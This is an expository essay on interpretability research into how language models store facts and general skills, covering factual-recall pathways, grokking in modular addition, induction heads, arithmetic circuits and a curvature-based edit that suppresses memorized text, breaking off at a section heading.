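Suppose a model adds the outputs of two neurons, and a positive sum means basketball while a negative sum means baseball. The first neuron outputs 3 for the basketball player LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. The second outputs −1 for James and −2 for Judge. Neither neuron alone gives the right sport for both players, but the sums, 2 for James and −1 for Judge, are correct. Each neuron in effect assigns an arbitrary number to every athlete, and training adjusts these numbers until the sums give the right sport.

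The team suggests that many neurons might each make a weak, independent prediction, with the errors cancelling out when the predictions are combined, but it did not establish this. It also acknowledges that the task didn't test recall alone, because some surnames hint at the sport. The failure doesn't show that facts have no location, since a fact can be stored in a particular place even if nobody can read it there.

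### Several routes to the same fact

A network may also have more than one way to recall a fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that must process a name before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the name's activations in some layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

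They did this for 2,000 prompts in each of two open models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. On average, the name's vector was ready by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Nearly every fact needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. In Llama, 33% of the routes skipped at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen.

For 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen, the search also found a second route, which was usually longer and ended much deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues can't tell whether the models normally use these second routes or only use them when an experimenter disrupts the first. Even a route used only after disruption would make a fact harder to delete.

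Their results offer another explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed at any step the computation needs, even one that only transforms information from elsewhere. A similar pattern appears in language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring any single MLP layer had an effect of at most about 0.03, while restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78. Adding the first attention layer raised the effect to 0.94.

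### Different weights for different questions

The way someone asks for a fact also affects which weights the model uses. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, compare language models with an ordinary database, where every query about the capital of France reads the same entry. They followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, from the start to the end of training. They asked for each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

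A model that could produce a fact in one format often did not produce it in another format it had already mastered. This happened in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it, and in 50.3% of cases for a model with 32 billion weights. If there were one entry per fact, the model should have produced the fact in both formats.

Some of these failures probably reflect partial knowledge rather than separate storage. Choosing the right capital from a list takes less knowledge than naming it. Similarly, the models that Davidson and colleagues tested could recognize an answer before they could supply it. When a model first knew a fact in a recognition format, the fact appeared on time in other formats (excluding true-or-false questions) in only 3 to 42% of cases, compared with 40 to 90% for facts it could already produce unaided.

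In the second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues searched for the weights themselves in two OLMo 2 models and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each combination of fact and format, they trained an on-off switch for every neuron and attention head. The training rewarded small sets of these components whose removal destroyed the answer in that format but left intact the same fact in other formats and other facts in the same format. It also required that copying the set's activations into a prompt with the name blanked out restore the answer. The researchers then tested each set on wordings that the search had not used.

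The sets did quite well on these tests. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format, and accuracy elsewhere by at most 8%. Copying the activations restored between 69% and slightly over 100% of the accuracy lost by blanking out the name. The researchers had required that the sets for different formats not overlap, but the sets hardly overlapped even without this rule.

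This is good evidence that some of the parts needed to recall a fact are specific to one way of asking for it. It is weaker evidence against a shared store, because removing one would damage every format, and the training penalized that damage, so the search would have avoided it. A model could keep the fact in one place, with separate connections to each format, and the search would find the connections. Copying activations doesn't rule this out, because it also finds parts that only carry an answer.

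The models depended less on any one set when they reasoned step by step before answering. When Gemma 2 9B was asked which country a landmark is in, removing the question format's own set lowered accuracy by 20 to 72% for direct answers but by only 12 to 30% with reasoning. Removing whichever other format's set did the most damage lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11 to 31% with reasoning. Written reasoning apparently lets a model recall the fact using a set that belongs to another question format. Someone who deletes a fact and then tests only one format may therefore miss that the model still has it.

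### Facts in the vector for a name

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric account in which the name's vector already contains the answers and the MLP layer picks out the one that answers the question. In the associative memory account, by contrast, an MLP layer holds the facts and the name is only a key.

In the simplest version, the vector for a name consists of blocks. Jordan's might have one block that encodes "basketball" and another that encodes "Brooklyn", his birthplace. Suppose each entry $x$ is 0 or 1, and a signal $b$ is 1 for the block the question asks about and 0 for the others. A neuron that computes

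$$\max(0,\; x + b - 1)$$

outputs $x$ when $b = 1$ and 0 when $b = 0$. A question about sport therefore lets only the "basketball" block through. The same neurons work for every athlete, because they contain no information about any of them.

With $N$ names and $R$ kinds of question, this design needs vectors with only about $6R \log N$ entries. But every name needs a vector of this size, and the total number of weights is similar to that of other designs. The design stores the facts in the table that gives each token its starting vector, rather than in the MLP layer.

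To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 2 to 16 random facts about each of 4,096 invented subjects. Training adjusted the subjects' starting vectors in some models and left them fixed at random values in others. With 16 facts per subject, perfect recall required vectors with 128 entries when they were trained and at least 512 when they were fixed.

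The researchers tested the MLP layer's role most directly after training. They froze the layer, invented a new set of random facts and calculated subject vectors to encode them. The layer answered many questions about the new facts without further training. It had learned how to select an answer, which is a skill by the definition used here, and the facts themselves were in the subject vectors.

When models had vectors too short to hold everything, 78 to 84% of their errors gave another attribute of the right subject, like naming Jordan's birthplace when asked for his sport. Chance would produce this in 0.37% of cases. At similar accuracy, such mistakes made up 39% of errors in models with random starting vectors, compared with 84% in the others.

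The evidence from full-size models is less direct. For each kind of question, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from a name's vector to the answer's output vector. They tested the maps on an established set of facts from Wikipedia, using only the facts each model knew. In three models, the maps ranked the right answer first 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The maps are only probes, so the model may not read the information this way.

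The signal was weaker in the starting vectors and peaked about three quarters of the way through the network. That makes sense, because most names span several tokens and "Jordan" appears in the names of many people. No row of the starting table can hold Michael Jordan's sport unambiguously, so earlier layers have to build a vector that does, and their weights must supply the facts. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of recall, with early layers acting as an associative memory and later layers selecting from what it returns.

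### How far facts have places of their own

The best evidence that recall can depend on very specific places in a network comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Multiplying the output of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. In total, 131 of the 200 neurons had a similarly selective effect.

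The researchers could also induce recall by activating a single neuron. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for an entity and activated the neuron for the entity that had been named. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time. When they activated another entity's neuron, or none, the figure was under 2%. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, so the 63% is somewhat inflated.

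These neurons are tied to a person or place rather than a single fact. Suppressing Obama's neuron disrupts recall of both his birthplace and his spouse, so it would be a poor way to remove just one of those facts. Multiplying a neuron's output by −3 also does more than switch it off, because it subtracts three times what the neuron normally adds. The neuron may work like an index entry, much as Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores keys to content held elsewhere. An index role would fit the finding that Qwen models rely heavily on attention to recall facts.

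Even the index is not perfectly specific. Yona and colleagues found the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and the same one for Troy and Helen of Troy. Shared words probably explain this, although misspellings, acronyms and translations of a name mostly led to its usual neuron. The effects were weaker and less consistent in other families of models. All 200 entities tested were famous, so little-known people may not have comparable neurons.

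Transformers can store facts in a replaceable part if they are designed to. Garcia and colleagues put their fact-storing MLP layers into small transformers and changed facts by swapping in a new layer. This worked almost perfectly, while earlier editing methods scored as low as 30% when used to change a tenth of the facts. Ordinary training doesn't seem to separate facts this cleanly.

Facts are only loosely localized in ordinary models. Many depend on early MLP layers at the last token of a name, and some famous names have a neuron that controls access to the facts about them. Recalling a single fact usually involves several layers, with different components used for different kinds of question, and the model can often retrieve the fact by a second pathway. This fits an associative memory with shared neurons better than a table with one entry per fact.

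The weights reading could still be right, because a store for facts doesn't have to give each fact its own neuron. But it does require that skills still work without the store. Elhelo and colleagues tested whether removing a set of parts damaged the model's recall of other facts or its answers to other question formats. Yona and colleagues tested the effect on other entities and whether the model could still continue a prompt fluently. Neither experiment measured the effect on arithmetic or on following a new rule.

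## How general skills are learned and held

The obvious way to test for a skill is to hold some inputs back from training and check whether the model gets them right. This is difficult with a large language model because nobody can reliably search its training data for every variant of a question. Much of what researchers know about how networks learn skills comes from tiny networks that learn a single task.

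### A network that memorizes first and calculates later

Modular addition works like a clock, on which four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 gives 7, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

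A network trained to add pairs of numbers soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, so it had memorized answers without learning to add. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. To do this it computes the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. For the pair $a$ and $b$, each possible answer $c$ then gets a score of roughly

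$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. The frequency $k$ is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle, and this network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because one frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Over all five frequencies, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

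Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network adds in this way. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar network without attention. They proved that each neuron gives a noisy signal at one frequency, and that the noise cancels when the network adds the signals up.

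Because they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it before it affected the test results. They took versions of the network from throughout training, removed the five frequencies from each one's output and measured the loss on the training pairs. The removal should barely raise the loss of a network that relies on memorized answers. For the first 1,400 epochs, the loss fell despite the removal. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the removal raised the loss more and more, although the network's ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The method was gradually replacing the memorized answers. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed the remaining memorized answers.

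### Why weight decay favors the method

The network changes its approach even though its training answers are already right, because of weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. It amounts to minimizing

$$L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never grokked.

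Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the penalty favors whichever solution gives confident answers with smaller weights. Memorizing another pair takes extra weight, while a method that already handles the pair needs none. Suppose memorizing takes 1 unit of weight per pair and the method takes 500 units in total. Memorizing 300 training pairs would then take less weight than the method, but memorizing 3,000 would take more.

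This account predicts that a network should lose a skill if its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues took a network that had grokked and continued training it on far fewer examples. Its accuracy on unseen pairs collapsed, which they call "ungrokking". This kind of forgetting is unusual because it doesn't require new material to overwrite the old. With a training set near the critical size, one network reached a final accuracy of 83% on unseen pairs, apparently by mixing the two solutions.

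Later experiments mostly agree about the role of weight decay. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found that raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to grok from 1,090 epochs to 83, but that the networks collapsed at 10. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that several alternatives to standard gradient descent fit the training pairs but never generalized, apparently because their updates kept restoring weight that the decay would otherwise have removed.

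Weight decay can't push a network to replace memorized facts with a general rule, as it can for skills. LeBron James's team can't be worked out from a rule, so the network has no solution with smaller weights to switch to and must keep storing each athlete's team separately.

Grokking is a less reliable guide to the order in which language models learn. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that networks usually learn shared structure first because a solution that works for many examples gets more frequent and more consistent updates than one that works for a single example. In the grokking experiments, the network was trained on a small set of examples thousands of times, which made memorizing unusually easy. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the delay between memorizing and generalizing disappears, and pretraining is probably closer to that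 case. The essay also points out that memorizing can protect a general rule, since a network that stores the flightless penguin as an exception doesn't have to distort what it has learned about other birds.

The addition method also shows that a skill needn't have its own component. The method was spread across the vectors for the numbers, the attention heads and the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues could distinguish it from the memorized answers by frequency, which is closer to a direction in weight space than to a place in the network.

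### Copying with induction heads

Some skills in language models depend heavily on a few components. Suppose a text mentions the company Orvane, which the software splits into the tokens "Or" and "vane". When "Or" appears again, "vane" is a good guess for the next token, even if the name never appeared in the model's training data. An induction head is an attention head that makes this prediction.

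An induction head needs help from a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains the token "Or" followed by "vane", and "Or" appears again later. At "vane", the earlier head adds the information that the previous token was "Or". At the second "Or", the induction head uses that information to find "vane" and makes it more likely as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the task takes two layers because "vane" and the second "Or" initially have nothing in common for a head to match. The paper also describes training a network with two attention layers and no MLP layers to do a simple version of the task.

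Induction heads form slowly during training, as the weights change, but they let a model use information that has appeared only once in its context window. If the context window is the fast store, induction heads are part of how the model retrieves information from it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that models learn from their context mainly through induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested a version of this idea on Llama-3-8B. In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. With ten labeled examples in the prompt, it got 91.3% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

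| Attention heads ablated | Induction heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
| 3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |

Ablating about ten of the model's 1,024 heads removed most of the ability. In another test, Crosbie and Shutova kept the top 1% of heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. Accuracy still fell to 65.3%, so most of the damage comes from losing this attention pattern.

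In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) give a different answer for tasks in ordinary language. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task, such as "give the opposite". If researchers average these outputs over many prompts for a task and add the result to a prompt with scrambled examples, most models recover most of their accuracy.

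Some heads act as both induction heads and function vector heads, which had confused earlier comparisons. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, models with more than a billion weights did no worse than when random heads were ablated. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. These results differ from the 2022 study's partly because that study used a different measure. It compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, and by this measure induction heads matter more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split.

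Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude function vector heads from their ablations, so their figures may overstate what induction heads contribute. But their letter-pattern tasks are closer to copying than most language tasks are, and the results of blocking only the attention pattern are hard to explain if induction doesn't matter on those tasks. Models probably use induction heads for copying and matching, and function vector heads to work out what task the examples demonstrate.

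In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function vector head become an induction head. The simpler skill, induction, may help a network learn the more abstract one.

Copying in a full language model involves MLP layers as well as attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in Pythia-70M, ablating the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP layer next to it lowered the score by 2.16. The comparison is somewhat unfair because an MLP layer is much larger than one head.

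### Which documents teach facts and which teach methods

The training data offer another way to distinguish skills from facts. Ruis and colleagues compared how a sample of training documents had influenced factual and mathematical answers from two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Retraining a model without each document would be far too expensive, so they used an approximation called an influence function. If $g_d$ is the gradient of the loss on a document and $g_a$ the gradient of the loss on an answer, the document's influence is about

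$$g_a^\top H^{-1} g_d$$

Without $H^{-1}$, this would be the overlap between the weight changes that training on the document and training on the answer would produce. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Its inverse gives more influence to weight changes in directions where the curvature is low.

Mathematical questions of the same type tended to share influential documents. Most factual questions didn't, and neither did most control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. The sharing was clearest for the 20 slope questions. For each one, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics. Across the 20 lists, such documents appeared 51 times, but there were only eight different ones.

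For the smaller model, a full answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for only 7.4% of the mathematical questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, other documents in the sample contained the result of an intermediate step but did not rank highly for influence.

Individual documents also mattered less for reasoning than for facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Surprisingly, in the larger model, a few top documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact in many documents to learn it, which would spread the influence on factual questions across more documents, but they warn that the result may be noise.

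The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents with the exact answers that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the strong correlations between questions support this view. A bigger limitation for locating skills is that their estimates cover only the MLP weights and treat attention as fixed, so they exclude whatever the documents taught the attention heads, including any induction heads. The study also excludes the later fine-tuning and covers only three kinds of mathematics.

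A more direct test is to choose the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) pretrained transformers on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that specific types of sequence improved specific reasoning abilities. This fits the idea that models learn methods from examples of a procedure, although these transformers were not general language models.

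### Does a language model have a method for addition?

Arithmetic is harder to classify than copying. Nikankin and colleagues give quite detailed evidence that models do it with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that combine to favor the right answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network work out the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do this well. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern such as "the first number is even".

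They then ablated the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on average on problems that fit the pattern, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems, as one would expect if several heuristics support each answer. The heuristics developed gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at every stage examined, with no sign of a grokking-like switch from one mechanism to another.

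Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something much closer to the small network's method. They studied addition of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. All three represent a number $a$ with one component that grows with $a$ and four circular ones,

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

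A circle with $T = 10$ gives the last digit, and one with $T = 100$ gives the position between 0 and 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix because, as the number increases, its representation goes around the circles while moving along the line.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers replaced a number's activations with the nine values from their formula, mapped back into the model's vector space. This restored the right answer almost as well as the original activations did. Removing just the helix hurt addition about as much as removing the activations completely.

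The two accounts are fairly compatible, since they could describe the same neurons. For 27 + 35, a neuron that favors answers ending in 2 could be reading the circle with $T = 10$, and one that favors answers between 55 and 65 could be reading the circle with $T = 100$. Together they favor 62. Nikankin and colleagues would call these two heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call them two readings of the same helix. Both studies also found that MLP layers perform most of the computation, using a small share of their neurons.

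Researchers disagree mainly about whether these parts form one procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the method's central step, which combines two helices into a third. Nikankin and colleagues argue that a genuine algorithm would not make the mistakes these models make. They found that when a model gets a problem wrong, it has plenty of relevant heuristics, but they don't boost the right answer enough. Such errors could also come from a sound method running on imprecise values. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest this when they propose that the circles make addition more accurate than the straight line alone would.

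A model may also use several methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that even small networks learn different circuits for modular addition when the training settings change. Both studies of language models used numbers that fit in a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time would need extra steps. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence for separate pathways for individual digits and concludes the question is still open.

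On either account, arithmetic depends on fairly specific parts of the network. About 45% of the neurons that matter for one operation don't matter for the other three. Depending on specific parts also makes arithmetic fragile. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 well-chosen neurons per layer reduced accuracy on a problem to nearly zero, so a weight edit aimed at something else could damage arithmetic without changing much of the network.

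### Do lower layers hold knowledge and upper layers reasoning?

Researchers often suggest that a transformer's lower layers hold knowledge and its upper layers do the reasoning. This idea combines work that found factual associations in the lower and middle MLP layers with work that found arithmetic and multi-step reasoning in the upper ones.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions from 24 benchmarks that they had classified as mainly about knowledge or mainly about reasoning. They measured what share of each layer's output was close to zero at the end of each question. In the lowest four layers, the two groups didn't differ significantly ($p = 0.19$). The measure depended heavily on how a question ends. Adding "Answer:" to every question changed how the benchmarks ranked, but the groups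 still didn't differ significantly ($p = 0.21$).

This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the share of values near zero is a crude sign of what a layer is doing. In a second test, Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict the right option in multiple-choice questions. On two knowledge benchmarks, the probes' accuracy kept rising through the middle and later layers. That doesn't fit the simple view that knowledge stays in the lower layers, but the model may have looked up the fact in an earlier layer and moved it to the last position in a later one. Wang and colleagues didn't ablate or patch anything, so their results can't show which layers a task needs.

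Experiments that do intervene in the network give a more useful picture:

| Step | Main components | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering what the model associates with a name | MLP layers | Lower layers |
| Copying what followed an earlier token | Induction heads | Lower to middle layers |
| Working out a task from examples | Function vector heads | Slightly higher than induction heads |
| Picking out the fact the question asks for | Attention heads | Middle and upper layers |
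| Adding two numbers | MLP layers | Upper half |

Models do process names in early layers and do arithmetic in late ones, as claimed. But copying is also a general skill, and it appears well below the layers that do arithmetic. Recalling a fact requires attention heads in higher layers to select it, in addition to the lower layers, and the alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues found often end much deeper in the network.

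How deep in the network a step happens seems to depend more on the order of the steps than on whether the step involves knowledge or reasoning. A model can't add two numbers at the last position until attention heads have brought them there, so addition has to come fairly late. But some questions require a calculation before a fact can be looked up. To name the US president whose number is 20 − 4, a model that answers without writing out any steps would have to do the subtraction before it could look up Lincoln. It couldn't do this if only the lower layers could look up facts.

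## Weights shared by many inputs and weights used by few

Facts and methods both draw on layers throughout a transformer, so depth is a poor way to tell them apart. Another approach is to sort weights by how many inputs depend on them. If changing the weights in some direction affects the model's output on almost every sentence, that direction probably supports a general ability, whereas one that affects only a single sentence more likely holds something specific to it. In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used this idea to stop a language model from reciting most of the text it had memorized, then tested what else the model had lost.

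### Loss curvature

If we move a model's weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in some direction, the loss changes by about

$$\epsilon\, s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2 c$$

Here $s$ is the slope of the loss in that direction and $c$ is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. By the end of training the average slope is close to zero, because gradient descent has already taken most of the steps that would lower the loss. How much a small change raises the loss then depends mainly on the curvature, so the weights can move much further in a flat direction than in a highly curved one before the loss rises noticeably.

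In the network with weights 3 and 1, the skill requires the weights to add up to 4, and the fact requires them to differ by 2. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 inputs use the skill, one uses the fact, and the loss is half the squared error. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes the sum by 0.2 and adds 0.02 to the loss on each skill input. Raising one weight and lowering the other by 0.1 adds the same 0.02 to the loss on the fact input but affects no other input, so the average loss rises by only 0.00002. The average loss is therefore 999 times flatter in the fact's direction than in the skill's. An edit that removed the weights' component in that flat direction would delete the fact and keep the skill.

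Earlier research had linked memorization to high curvature, which seems to contradict this. But that research measured the loss on one memorized example at a time. When a model has memorized something exactly, a slight change to the relevant weights can ruin it, so the loss on that example curves sharply. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples, and each memorized example has its own sharp direction. Suppose there are 1,000 examples. A direction with curvature 1 on all of them averages 1. A direction with curvature 100 on one example and 0 on the rest averages 0.1. The second direction is a hundred times sharper for its own example and ten times flatter overall. (Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions largely cancel in the average. "Dilute" would be more accurate, since their measure of curvature is never negative.)

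More recent work also links narrow learning to sharpness. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* describes fine-tuning Pythia-70M on mixtures with different shares of narrow data, then training it on ordinary text again. The larger the share of narrow data, the more curvature contributed to the change in the model's loss on the narrow data.

### Estimating curvature in a large model

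The complete table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its Hessian would have nearly 2 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead use K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015.

For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is $g a^\top$, where $a$ is the vector of activations entering the matrix and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. The Fisher information matrix $F$ averages the products of all pairs of entries in this gradient, and it serves as a stand-in for the average curvature. K-FAC simplifies $F$ by assuming that $a$ and $g$ vary independently, which gives

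$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of $G$ multiplies every entry of $A$. For the matrix above, researchers need to store only about 137 million numbers. They also don't need labeled data, because they compute $g$ for a next token sampled from the model's own predictions.

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are uncorrelated patterns in the layer's input, and the eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the average squared strength of pattern $v_j$. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are directions in the layer's output, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along $u_i$. The product $u_i v_j^\top$ is a component of the weight matrix that adds $u_i$ to the output when the input contains $v_j$. K-FAC estimates the curvature of the loss along this component as $\lambda_i \mu_j$.

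The independence assumption is least accurate for components that few examples use, which are the ones that matter here. Suppose the one example with curvature 100 has a squared input strength of 10 and a squared gradient of 10 along some component, and the other 999 examples have zero for both. The true average curvature is 0.1. K-FAC averages the two factors separately and gets $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, so the component looks a thousand times flatter than it is. This error probably helps an edit aimed at memorized text, but it makes the ranking penalize rarity more heavily than true curvature would. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a correction called EK-FAC, which measures the curvature along each component directly but requires another pass through the data.

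According to *LSVD* (2026), K-FAC can also overestimate or underestimate the curvature of an entire layer. That makes comparisons between layers unreliable, but Merullo and colleagues rank components only within a single matrix. Some direct evidence also suggests that the approximation is good enough for editing. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier small enough to compute the exact curvature, and K-FAC preserved the network's earlier abilities almost as well as the exact curvature did.

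### The edit

Merullo and colleagues estimated $A$ and $G$ from about 20 million tokens of training text for OLMo 2 7B. They then rewrote each weight matrix $W$ in terms of the components:

$$C = U_G^\top W U_A$$

The columns of $U_G$ and $U_A$ are the eigenvectors $u_i$ and $v_j$, so $C_{ij}$ is the amount of component $u_i v_j^\top$ in the weight matrix. They ranked the eigenvector pairs by $\lambda_i \mu_j$ and kept the highest-ranked pairs that together held 60% of the total curvature. They then set every other entry of $C$ to zero and converted the result back into a weight matrix.

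Keeping 60% of the curvature can mean deleting far more than 40% of the components. For example, if the eigenvalues of $G$ are 4 and 1 and those of $A$ are 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total, so the edit deletes the other three.

The ranking also doesn't account for how much of each component the matrix contains. By the same approximation, deleting a component raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i \mu_j C_{ij}^2$, so deleting a flat component with a large $C_{ij}$ can raise the loss more than deleting a sharper one with a small $C_{ij}$. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public project to reproduce the edit on the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, proposes ranking by $\lambda_i \mu_j C_{ij}^2$ instead. The project provides code and lists the original paper's figures as expected results, but it reports no measurements of its own, so it is not yet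 a replication.

Although the method doesn't need a list of texts to remove, the researchers used about 500 memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how much to delete. They chose layers 23 to 25 of 32, and edited the two matrices in each MLP layer that take the running vector as input. Before editing, they found that memorized passages activated the flattest half of the input patterns at layer 22 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

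### How much recitation the edit removes

The main test used training passages that the unedited model could continue for 48 tokens. In a second test, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of famous quotations. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that the loss rises on listed passages and stays low on other text. The other method uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies its input, then keeps the strongest directions. This method uses no data.

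| OLMo 2 7B | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A rise from 19.0 to 22.8 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 17%, which is a substantial drop.

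BalancedSubnet worked well on passages from the same source as its list but much less well on the quotations. The curvature edit carried over better to the quotations, which suggests that different memorized texts depend on similar parts of the curvature ranking. However, SVD did about as well without measuring curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions in a matrix may happen to line up with the high-curvature ones, but they didn't test this directly. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-weight model, where 27.7% of quotations remained memorized after it, compared with 39.6% after SVD.

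The edited model can also still reproduce some memorized text. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average number of tokens it reproduced correctly rose from 6.6 to 13.3. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

### Correct reasoning and a wrong sum

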